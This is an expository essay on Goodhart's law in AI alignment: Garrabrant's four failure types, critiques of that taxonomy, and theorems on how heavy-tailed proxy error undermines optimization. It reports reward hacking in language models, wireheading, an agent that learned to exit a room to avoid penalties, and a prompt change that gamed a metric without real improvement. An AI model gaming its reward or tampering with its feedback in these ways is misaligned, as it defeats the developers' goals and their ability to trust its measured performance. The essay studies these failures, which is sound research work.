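# Sorting Alignment Failures by Statistical Mechanism or by Agency

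## Proxies, true goals and the four types of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone optimizes for it. It applies wherever people cannot directly measure what they want and pursue a stand-in instead. Schools want students to learn, but they reward test scores. Companies that train language models want good answers, but they optimize a score that should track good answers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, treat the law as a family of failures with different causes, but they disagree about how to sort them. Some sort them by the statistical relation between the measure and the goal. Others first ask whether another party with its own aims is exploiting the measure. The best-known list, which the researcher Scott Garrabrant published in 2017, combines the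 two approaches.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had picked. In a paper published that year by the Reserve Bank of Australia, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* dealt with the auditing of British universities.

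Goodhart's own account of the episode, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Neither wording gives a mechanism, and several could explain the monetary case. Banks and borrowers may have changed their behavior in response to the new policy. The oil shock may have pushed economies into conditions that the old data did not cover. And anyone who picks the indicator with the best past record is picking partly for luck, so the indicator will tend to do worse afterward.

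### Proxy, true goal and optimization pressure

V is the true goal, the value that a designer places on each possible outcome, and U is the proxy, the measure that the designer optimizes instead. For a large language model, V is what the developers want from an answer, and nobody observes it directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists ratings by human annotators, labels from another AI model, and programs that check answers as the usual sources of U. It counts U as misspecified whenever U ranks outputs in a different order than V would.

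A proxy can be wrong everywhere and still do no harm if it ranks outputs in the same order as the true goal. Suppose U = V + c, where c is a constant. Every score is off by c, but the output with the highest U also has the highest V, however many outputs there are to choose from. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to show that imperfection alone does not make a proxy fail. Problems arise when the error is larger for some outputs than for others, because optimization then favors the outputs where it is large.

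Optimization pressure is how strongly someone optimizes for U. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers from a model, scoring each one with U, and keeping the highest-scoring answer. A larger n means more pressure. Researchers also use a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized system's output distribution from the original distribution. Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before, so the divergence it produces cannot exceed log n.

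Experimenters can measure how optimization pressure affects V if they build a setting in which V is known. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as V. It judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on those judgments to serve as U. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of design in 2023 and found that V at first rises with the square root of the divergence, then stalls or falls past some point. Aouad and colleagues' law also accounts for the amount of data. The gain in V grows roughly as √min{log N, K}, where N is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The law fits their results closely, with an R² between 97 and 99 percent.

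The reason for the log N term is easy to follow. In their theoretical model the true values of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. N comparisons involve at most 2N answers, and about every other answer the optimizer knows nothing. So it can do no better than find the best of those 2N, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent. A developer who lets K grow much beyond log N is pushing on a proxy that has no more information to give, and risks losing some of the gain. (The square root comes from the normal distribution. True values with a different spread would produce a different curve.)

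V does not have to fall, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for best-of-n and some similar methods, with a bounded true reward, V changes direction at most once as the pressure grows. V can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which the paper calls reward hacking), or fall and then rise. Someone who knows only that U is imperfect cannot predict which will happen.

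### Selection and intervention

Someone can get a higher U by selection or by intervention. Selection means choosing among existing options without changing them, while intervention means acting on the world to push U up. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness* describes intervening on a variable as taking control of it, so that its value is fixed regardless of what its usual causes would have produced. For example, a basketball coach who drafts the tallest applicants is selecting on height, while one who puts the existing team in platform shoes is intervening on it.

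Selection leaves the links between U and V in place. The tall applicants grew tall in the ordinary way, so their height still comes with whatever usually accompanies it, such as reach. The shoes add height without adding reach. Garrabrant's example of pure selection is a programmer who chooses between algorithms by running them on test inputs. The winner's score may be partly luck, but choosing it doesn't change how well any of the algorithms performs. Rewriting an algorithm to give the right outputs on those particular inputs would be an intervention, and its test score would no longer be the same evidence of how well it performs.

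### Garrabrant's four types

Garrabrant proposed the list in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which describes at least four mechanisms by which a proxy fails when someone optimizes it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit where Garrabrant worked, repeated the definitions in a March 2018 announcement, *New paper*, with a basketball example for each.

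Regressional failure is the mildest. When people select for a proxy, they select for the goal and also for the difference between the two. In the simplest model, U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is noise. An option with a very high U probably has a high V, but it probably also has a high X, so its V will tend to be lower than its U. If V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, an option that scores 4 on U has an expected V of 2, and an option that scores 3 has an expected V of 1.5. The option with the higher score is still the better choice, but its score overestimates the V to expect. In the basketball version, height helps a player, but the best player Garrabrant could point to was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. The winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have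 overestimated the prize, is the same effect.

Extremal failure can occur because worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds in which people saw it track the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball at all. Height and basketball ability can still correlate across the whole population, because people like Wadlow are too rare to affect the statistics much.

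Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example. Two correlated normal variables, U and V, are restricted to a circle centered on the origin, which represents the limit of what is physically possible. A search samples points inside the circle and keeps the one with the highest U. As the number of samples grows, V at first rises along with U. But the point in the circle with the greatest U has a V of zero, and with enough samples the search ends up close to it. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of five standard deviations, the expected V peaks at about 2.7, when U is near 3.7, and falls below 1 by the time U reaches 4.9. Without the circle, V would keep rising, and only regressional failure would remain. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extremal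 failure harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning.

Causal failure requires an intervention. If V causes U, or a third factor causes both, then U and V will correlate, but raising U by a route that does not involve V will not change V. In the example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height correlates with basketball skill and takes up basketball. Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other examples. Garrabrant distinguishes causal failure from the other types by testing whether it disappears when one samples a world with a high U without intervening to raise U. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI, and gave as the reason that most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise.

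Adversarial failure involves another agent, whose goal W competes with V for the same resources. If that agent knows that someone is optimizing U as a proxy for V, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, so that they no longer coincide with high values of V. For example, aspiring professional players who know that scouts look for height might lie about how tall they are. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

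*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes a case of this kind, in which a statistician fits a linear prediction model to honest data and then publishes it. The people whom the model will score, such as applicants for credit, can inflate their reported characteristics at a cost. Suppose the model gives a characteristic the weight β, and inflating it by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2. Each applicant inflates by β/*c*, where a little more would cost as much as it adds to the score, which makes the prediction too high by β²/*c*. Everyone's score rises by the same amount, so a lender who only ranks applicants loses nothing, while a lender who relies on the predicted level is misled. If the cost instead depends on the size of the inflation relative to the true value, applicants with higher true values inflate more, and the error differs from person to person.

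### The regulator with a threshold

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) published a more formal version, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a few months after the original post. It starts with a single actor, the regulator, who faces a system with many possible states. The regulator lacks the complete knowledge needed to act on V, so it sets a threshold c and permits only states where U is at least c. (The paper writes G for V, the goal, and M for U, the metric.) Raising c increases the optimization pressure. In the noise model, a higher c still raises the average V of the permitted states, but by less than it raises the average U. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this gap as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

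They divide extremal failure into two types. In the first, model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is accurate enough where the data lie, but selection moves the system to a region where the simplification matters. Their example is a polynomial with its higher-order terms left out because they were too small to notice. Suppose that V = U − 0.01U³ and that all the observations have U between 0 and 1. Within that range, the rule "V equals U" is never wrong by more than 0.01, but at U = 10 it predicts a V of 10 when the true V is zero. The true relationship is the same in both regions, so a better model would have captured it.

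In a change of regime, by contrast, the regulator may have learned the correct relationship for the observed region and still go wrong, because another relationship takes over past some value of U. More data from below that value would not help. In the paper's simple model, V equals U plus one constant up to a boundary, and U plus another constant beyond it. An anemometer may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, so the damage at a given reading is greater than the old data would suggest. The world itself may also change at the boundary, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

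Causal failure occurs when the regulator intervenes, rather than only selecting as in the cases so far. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it does not require ignorance. A planner may use a good model of where the wind blows to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. They distinguish three places where an intervention can break the connection between the proxy and the goal.

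- With a shared cause, some X drives both U and V, and the regulator pushes X to its maximum. Take two tests whose scores correlate, partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, a source of the correlation goes away, and a score on one test becomes a weaker guide to the other. The students may be better off all the same. What has got worse is the usefulness of the measure for any further selection.
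- With an intermediary, V affects U by way of X, and the regulator sets X. U can then rise with no change in V, and the two become independent. A clinic that judged recovery by how much pain its patients report, and then handed out painkillers, would be doing this.
- Metric manipulation is the bluntest case, in which the regulator sets U directly. A teacher who changes the grades has made them useless as a measure of learning and has taught nobody anything.

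In this scheme, a regulator who misunderstands the causes but only selects does not suffer causal failure. Overlooking an intermediary, for example, means missing a source of noise between V and U, which makes regressional failure worse under selection. The same mistake can therefore get a different label depending on what the regulator does next.

### How the variables relate, and who is acting

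Manheim and Garrabrant classify the case of the teacher who changes the grades as metric manipulation, on the assumption that the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is instead an agent whose goals differ from those of the regulator who uses the grades, the case falls under the adversarial type, even though the grades, the learning and the causal diagram connecting them stay the same.

This happens because three of the four types are defined by how U and V are connected, while the fourth, adversarial failure, requires a second agent with a different goal. Recognizing regressional failure requires knowing about the error in U. Extremal failure requires knowing how U and V relate at values of U that nobody has yet observed, and causal failure requires knowing which variable causes which and where the intervention took place. The causal definition also mentions someone acting, but this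 is the regulator, who is present in all four types. The definition of adversarial failure doesn't specify a statistical mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant say that other agents produce the effect "following any of the earlier paradigms", whether they act on their own account or in response to incentives the regulator has created.

People still draw on both ideas when they use the list. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the four types as separating benign drift in a proxy from optimization that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal, a distinction based on what the optimizer is doing. A few sentences later, it describes the gap as a property of the proxy, regardless of what the optimizer intends.

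The choice matters because engineers use a label to decide what to do next, and Garrabrant's post recommends a different remedy for each type. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case from Wahi (2026) in which a change to a prompt raised a measure of "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by mimicking wording, without improving the system's precision at identifying defects. An engineer who calls this a causal failure will look for the route by which wording affects the score and close it, while one who calls it adversarial will expect whatever produced the change to find another route, and will plan for several rounds of fixes. To choose between the two plans, they would have to agree on whether the process that produced the new prompt is an agent with its own goal, and the 2018 definitions include no criteria for deciding that.

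## The objection that the four types mix two kinds of definition

In 2019 a user called Grue_Slinky raised three complaints about Garrabrant's list on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Grue_Slinky first made them in a short comment and then developed them in a post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*. The adversarial type seemed too broad to be of much use, and regressional failure did not seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The third complaint was that the list defines regressional and extremal failure (and perhaps causal failure) in statistical terms, but adversarial failure in terms of agents. Grue_Slinky was less sure of this complaint than of the other two, and admitted in the comment to not knowing how to draw up a better list.

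### Why mixed definitions are a problem

An ideal list of types puts every case under exactly one heading. The easiest way to guarantee this is to ask one question whose possible answers exclude each other. Every whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 3 when divided by four, so sorting whole numbers by remainder leaves no gaps or overlaps. A list that draws on two questions can have both. If someone sorts animals into mammals, birds, reptiles and pets, a pet dog belongs in two groups and a wild frog in none.

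Garrabrant's list similarly sorts failures both by how U and V diverged and by who caused the divergence. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so each such case is both adversarial and of another type. Garrabrant's 2017 post gives a reason to expect overlap with extremal failure: few states of the world have an extreme U, and an adversary can manipulate a few states more easily than all of them.

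Mixing the two kinds of definition also makes gaps harder to rule out. For the statistical types, one could try to list every way a joint distribution or causal diagram can mislead someone who relies on it, and show that each falls under a type. A type defined by who is involved doesn't fit into such a proof. The proof doesn't need that type if the mechanisms already cover every adversarial case, and if they don't, nobody knows what else is missing. Garrabrant wrote of "at least" four mechanisms and never claimed that the list was complete.

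Redefining adversarial failure in statistical terms would still leave some overlap between the types. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, every inexact proxy is subject to regressional failure, so it is also present in extremal and causal cases. Anyone who wants one label per case has to judge which mechanism caused most of the harm, and the definitions don't specify how to decide.

By the time of the post, Grue_Slinky had more or less accepted the mixture. Goodhart's law seemed too varied for any single formalism, and a list with mixed definitions might be the best anyone could realistically do. Mateusz later tried to do better with a list that is meant to be complete because all its types follow from the single principle that every Goodhart failure comes from a mistaken picture of the causal relationships involved.

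### Whether noise alone is a Goodhart failure

Grue_Slinky maintained the complaint about regressional failure. The post compares regressional failure with four definitions of Goodhart's law. G1 is the familiar wording about a measure that becomes a target, and G2 is Goodhart's original, about a regularity that collapses under pressure. Grue_Slinky wrote the other two.

- G3: someone who wants V, but has access only to an imperfect, correlated proxy U, will often fail to optimize V.
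- G4: the same as G3, except that the failure must go beyond the "irreducible error" that comes from the imperfect correlation.

Regressional failure does not fit G1 or G2 if the noise is the same everywhere. In the earlier model, with a standard normal V and equally large noise, the expected V of an option is half its U, and V has a standard deviation of about 0.7 around that value. Both facts hold at U = 4 as well as at U = 0, so selecting on U does not make it a worse measure of V than the mediocre one it already was. Grue_Slinky makes the point with basketball. If seven-footers are on average better players than people of 6′3″, height remains as useful a guide as it ever was, even though the best player is not the tallest.

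Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a "collapse of the statistical relationship" between goal and proxy, and the correlation between U and V does fall sharply here, from 0.71 across all options to about 0.30 among the 1 percent with the highest U. Grue_Slinky notes that correlations usually drop in this way, but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind. The drop would be a poor basis for the type anyway, because the correlation is the same among the 1 percent with the lowest U, which nobody is trying to select. It drops in the top 1 percent because those options have similar scores, so noise accounts for more of the differences between them.

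If luck in the choice of indicator explains part of what Goodhart saw in the 1970s, noise partly fits the wording of G2, since an observed regularity weakens after someone has chosen it. But this weakening would have been just as great if the banks had never used the measure they picked to control anything.

Under G3, regressional failure does count, but so does almost everything else. Garrabrant accepts in the post that whenever people do anything other than what is best for their goal, one could view them as optimizing some proxy. Grue_Slinky prefers G4, because the name "Goodhart" suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong, whereas the ordinary loss from using an imperfect measure is expected.

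Grue_Slinky allows, however, that people may underestimate how much they lose by selecting on a proxy that correlates highly with the goal. In the model above, U and V have a correlation of 0.71, which many people would call strong. Yet if someone picks the option with the highest U out of a million, about 300 of the options have a V above the expected V of that pick. Grue_Slinky would accept "regressional" as a name for people's surprise at this loss, but wants the definition to make that meaning explicit.

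Oddly, G4 also splits regressional failure in two. Suppose option A scores 4 with a noise variance of 3, and option B scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5. If V is again standard normal, the expected V is U divided by one plus the noise variance, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Someone who goes by the score will pick A and can expect to lose one point. Anyone who knew the noise levels could have avoided this loss, so it is not irreducible and counts under G4.

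Mateusz's definition leads to the same division. It requires that the result fall short of expectations and that people who learn this see that they should have acted differently. Noise that only adds to the outcome doesn't change which action is best, and Mateusz treats mistakes about it as relatively mild. But if the best action depends on how the noise is distributed, such a mistake can lead to the wrong choice.

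Grue_Slinky's complaint therefore holds for uniform noise but not for uneven noise. Keeping uniform noise on the list is also useful in practice, because anyone who applies G4 has to know the size of the irreducible error to subtract it. Without that figure, an engineer may mistake an ordinary shortfall for something worse. The historical point is largely settled, because Manheim and Garrabrant had already conceded in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

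### Dividing the adversarial type

The complaint about the adversarial type also became milder. In the post, Grue_Slinky calls the type a good category to have but an extremely broad one, and suggests some ways to divide it, warning that they are "half-baked". Grue_Slinky starts with a designer with goal V who must delegate to an agent with goal W, then considers how the designer can get the agent's incentive, U, wrong.

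One way is to create an unforeseen maximum, where U is highest somewhere the designer would not want the agent to go. Another is to create misshapen gradients, where U may be highest in the right place but the incentives along the way point in the wrong direction. Grue_Slinky's example is a tax of 10 percent on incomes up to a threshold and 15 percent on the whole of any income above it. If the threshold is $50,000, a person who earns exactly that much keeps $45,000, while a person who earns one dollar more keeps about $42,500. Earning more than $50,000 leaves a person worse off until they earn about $52,900, so people near the threshold have a reason to work less.

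The post gives a second example from machine learning. Someone was training an agent to navigate a room, and each episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Inside the room, penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach. The agent learned to leave quickly and score zero, because staying risked a negative score.

The third idea is corrupted information. Grue_Slinky suggests that wireheading, in which a system tampers with the source of its own reward, might be the case where an agent has so much influence over the reporting that deceiving the designer is easier than achieving the goal. Grue_Slinky compares this to the executives of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who received bonuses for reporting higher earnings and inflated the company's statements, but leaves open whether the two belong in the same category. For someone looking for a remedy they probably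 do, since both would be helped by checking the facts in a way the agent cannot influence.

Oddly, some of these subdivisions depend little on an adversary. An unforeseen maximum is a feature of U. Misshapen gradients depend on U and on how the optimizer searches, and a simple program that only steps uphill, with no aims of its own, would get stuck in the same places. Grue_Slinky accepts that the new categories need not be subtypes of adversarial failure. An engineer could use them without first deciding whether the optimizer is an agent, a decision the original type requires.

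David Manheim, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied in a comment below the post. Manheim welcomed the criticism and said that earlier work had either acknowledged Grue_Slinky's points or addressed them. Manheim mostly conceded the criticism of the adversarial type, describing it as less clear than the other types and in need of further work. Manheim's earlier post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, had put off adversarial cases while calling them "arguably more important". In the reply, Manheim attributed this to the difficulty of those cases and to not having been clear enough about how they worked. Manheim also said that a later paper on multi-agent settings had cleared up less of the confusion than hoped, though it did argue that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures with different causes.

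The 2018 paper had already divided the type according to where the agent's motive comes from. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, the agent has goals of its own and exploits the regulator's choice of metric. In a cobra effect, the regulator supplies the motive by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The Fannie Mae bonuses would be a cobra effect under this scheme and corrupted information under Grue_Slinky's. The two labels are compatible because one concerns the origin of the motive and the other the flaw in the incentive.

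Manheim also objected, in effect, to starting from delegation. Many multi-agent failures involve a principal and an agent, but some are tragedies of the commons, in which several parties overuse a shared resource, and in others one agent directly corrupts another. Subdivisions that begin with a designer delegating a task would miss the last two kinds.

### Four standards for a classification

Grue_Slinky's post ends with a suggestion to sort existing collections of examples into the four types. The suggested collections are a list of AI systems that exploited flaws in their specifications, Wikipedia's human examples of perverse incentives, and the mostly adversarial examples in a paper on mesa-optimization, where a trained model becomes an optimizer with its own objective. Sorting them could count for or against a classification only if there were a standard of success, and four standards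 seem reasonable.

A classification should be exclusive, so that no case belongs to two types. This matters most when comparing remedies. If half of the extremal cases are also adversarial, and a fix works on half of the extremal cases, it is hard to tell which feature determined whether the fix worked. The classification should also be exhaustive, because designers who use it to check a system will not look for failures it omits.

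People who know the same facts should apply the same labels, but even one person can find it hard to choose between them. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* tries to classify what happens when someone gains power and others begin to give way in arguments. The case feels adversarial to the writer if the others are deliberately deceiving the powerful person, and regressional if the powerful person notices that acting with higher status gets more agreement. By Garrabrant's definitions, the second case could equally be causal, because higher status produces agreement whether or not the person is right.

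Finally, a label should make people more likely to choose a fix that works. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, hoped that a consistent classification would help researchers find solutions to whole classes of problems at once. Garrabrant's list offers some of this help. For example, keeping a metric secret may stop employees from gaming it but does not address noise.

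The remedy standard deserves the most weight. Sorting failures by the day of the week on which someone noticed them would be exclusive, exhaustive and easy to apply, but it would not help anyone fix them. Overlapping types can still be useful if each label points to its own fix, just as a doctor can treat a patient for two illnesses at once.

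## The case for sorting by statistical mechanism

People who sort Goodhart failures by statistical mechanism look for the feature of the joint distribution of U and V, or of the causal diagram connecting them, that stopped a higher proxy U from bringing a higher V. They can write that feature as a formula and look for it in data, and the formula gives the same result whoever is pushing on U.

### One proxy with three outcomes

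The example U = V + X shows how much this approach can explain. As before, let V and the error X be independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so U and V have a correlation of 0.71. The effect of optimizing U depends on this correlation, on the shape of X's distribution, and on whether the optimizer selects or intervenes.

If V and X are both normal, the expected V at a given U is U × Cov(U,V)/Var(U), a formula that Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas use in their post *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*. Here it gives half of U, so the expected V keeps rising as U rises. Large values of a normal variable become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1 percent of the values above 4 are also above 5. An option with a U of 10 therefore most likely has a fairly large V and a fairly large X, because an enormous value of either would be much less probable.

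If X instead has a heavy tail, extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. With this distribution, the correlation is still 0.71, but more than half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. Because a larger error is only a little less likely than a large one, an option with an extreme U probably has an extreme error and an ordinary V. The expected V peaks at about 1.5, when U is near 3, and then falls toward its average of 0 as U increases.

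In the third case, someone sets U to 4 directly, like the teacher who changes the grades. The expected V stays at 0, as it would if U were set to any other value, whatever the distribution of X.

| U | Expected V: selection, normal error | Expected V: selection, heavy-tailed error | Expected V: intervention on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
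| 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 0 |

At U = 3 the two kinds of error give almost the same result, but at U = 10 they differ by a factor of more than ten. Someone who knew the error was heavy-tailed would stop selecting at around U = 3. Intervening on U doesn't help at any value, so it has no good stopping point.

Garrabrant's labels hide part of this. Kwa and Thomas say their post is about regressional failure, and both selection columns fit Garrabrant's definition of it. So the type Garrabrant considers mildest includes a case in which strong optimization achieves nothing. An engineer would learn more from the distribution of X than from the name of the type.

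The numbers also don't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose U is a shop's monthly sales figure. The error X might have a heavy tail because a faulty till occasionally adds a zero, or because a manager occasionally does. If both produce errors of the same size equally often, and neither is more likely to do so in a good month than in a bad one, head office should discount a record figure by the same amount in either case.

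### How tails decide the outcome

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the contrast between the two selection columns is general. Their theorems assume that V and X are independent, and they model optimization as accepting only options with U above a threshold t. The first theorem applies when X has a tail so heavy that if two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. V's tail must also be thinner than X's by more than a factor of t. As t rises, the expected V of the accepted options then approaches its value without selection. The second theorem applies when X's tail is so thin that the chance of X exceeding t + 1, given that it exceeds t, goes to zero. The expected V then rises without limit, provided V itself has no upper limit. If the tail of X falls off like exp(−x^c), the boundary between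 the two cases is at c = 1.

They call the first outcome catastrophic, and a commenter on the earlier post objected that ending up where one started is hardly a catastrophe. Kwa and Thomas replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model that loses an old skill while learning a new one. They also pointed out that a company whose alignment training leaves its model no better than before would count this as a bad result. (The paper goes on to prove that a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, can fail when the error is heavy-tailed.)

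El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model but measure the correlation between U and V among the fraction of options with the highest U. They call the effect weak if this correlation falls to zero as the fraction shrinks, because optimizing U further is then useless, and strong if it becomes negative, because optimizing U further is then harmful.

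In their simplest case, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, here with an average of 0.1. Once the threshold for U is above 1, every option needs a positive error to pass. Exponential errors are memoryless, which means that errors above any given level exceed it by 0.1 on average. Options that pass therefore exceed the threshold by 0.1 on average, whatever their V, and the size of U gives no further information about V. This happens once the designer accepts only the top 10 percent of options. The effect is weak, because the expected V stays at about 0.9 from then on and a stricter designer neither gains nor loses.

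If errors follow a power law, in which the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^−β, an error known to exceed x does so by an average amount that grows with x. The average size of such an error is x(β−1)/(β−2), which is 1.5x when β is 4. Suppose the threshold is 10. An option with a V of 0 needs an error above 10 to pass, and such errors average 15, so its U averages 15. An option with a V of 1 needs an error above only 9, and those average 13.5, so its U averages 14.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that the correlation between U and V can get as low as −0.5. As the threshold rises, the average V of the options that pass rises at first, then falls back to the average for all options.

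When V and X are both normal, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Roughly, U remains informative within the selected group as long as the group is larger than a fraction exp(−1/(2ε²)) of all options, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of V. For an overall correlation of 0.99 between U and V, that fraction is about one in 50 billion.

For power-law errors, the same correlation gives far less protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than about ε can be counterproductive. A designer would then have to keep at least about half of the options at a correlation of 0.9, and at least about 14 percent at 0.99. To pick the top 1 percent safely, the designer would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for one family of distributions. In another of their examples, where V also follows a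 power law, ε is 1/256, but the harm starts only when the designer selects about one option in four million.

Whether heavy tails do harm depends on which tail is heavier. If V and X both follow power laws and V's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top options goes to 1. A few options then have exceptionally high V, and an option with an enormous U is most likely one of them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not settle what happens when the error is log-normal. In their numerical results, V rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high, but they warned that the calculation might be unreliable. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, have since proved a theorem which implies that the second rise can't last. They assume that V is bounded and independent of the error. Under normal error, V climbs to its maximum as U grows. Under Laplace error, whose tail falls off exponentially,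 V levels off above its average. Under any error with a heavier tail, including log-normal error, V returns to its average.

They also simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 512 candidates at six levels of correlation between U and V. With the heaviest tails, V declined within that range at every level of correlation. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and changed where it began, but didn't remove it. With a t distribution of 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. This supports the view that the tail, rather than the correlation, determines whether V eventually declines.

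A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests where heavy tails might come from. A recommendation algorithm picks content, and users' tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The proxy is the satisfaction that a designer predicts, and the designer's only mistake is giving the users' original tastes ten times too much weight. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between U and V was 0.8, yet the algorithm with the highest U had a V of 986, while the highest available V was 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed, though no one in the simulation was trying to exploit anything. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a feedback loop between an algorithm and its users can be enough to produce such errors.

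### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of V, and critics attacked that assumption first. One commenter on Kwa and Thomas's post gave the example of smiles as a proxy for happiness. A smiling face ordinarily belongs to a happy person, but in a world full of artificial smiling faces, smiles have nothing to do with happiness, and the commenter didn't expect the difference between the two to behave like independent noise.

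The data support the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. One test was ambiguous, but overall the scores were consistent with light tails, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors have light tails too. If those errors were also independent of V, V should have kept rising under optimization, but Gao and colleagues had already found that it fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V.

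They give an example of how fragile the good outcome is. Let V be standard normal and let the error be normal with a variance of 4. If the two are independent, selection on U makes V rise without limit. Now remove the error entirely whenever V lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The proxy is more accurate than before, and perfectly accurate for the best options. But almost every option with a very high U now comes from the middle range, because only options there have any error to lift them, and so V can't get past 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It should be 1, since an option at the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error, but their point holds.)

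El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is thickest where V is lowest. Selection on U then drives V down without limit. A designer who checked the proxy's bias and variance at each level of V would find nothing wrong.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically and redefine the labels, which changes how some cases are classified. The 2024 definitions depend on the correlation among the top options, so two normal variables count as a weak case even though V rises forever. The 2025 definitions depend first on where V ends up. The effect is benign if the correlation vanishes but V still goes to its maximum, weak if V stays short of its maximum, and strong if V goes to its minimum.

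| V and the error X | What happens to V as selection on U gets stricter | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| V uniform, X exponential, independent | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| V uniform, X power law, independent | Rises, then returns to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Both power laws, V's tail thicker, independent | Rises without limit, and U stays informative | None | None |
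| V exponential, X largest where V is small | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

For normal variables, dependence matters little. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome stays benign whatever the covariance between V and X, provided that V has the larger variance. The covariance changes only the rate at which expected V rises with U. If V has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the expected V at U = 4 is about 2.7 when they are independent, 2.4 when their covariance is 0.5, and 4 when it is −0.5. In the last case, a high V tends to come with a negative error, so an option needs an especially high V to reach the same score. Dependence matters little here because expected V is a linear function of U, so the slope is the same among extreme options as among ordinary ones.

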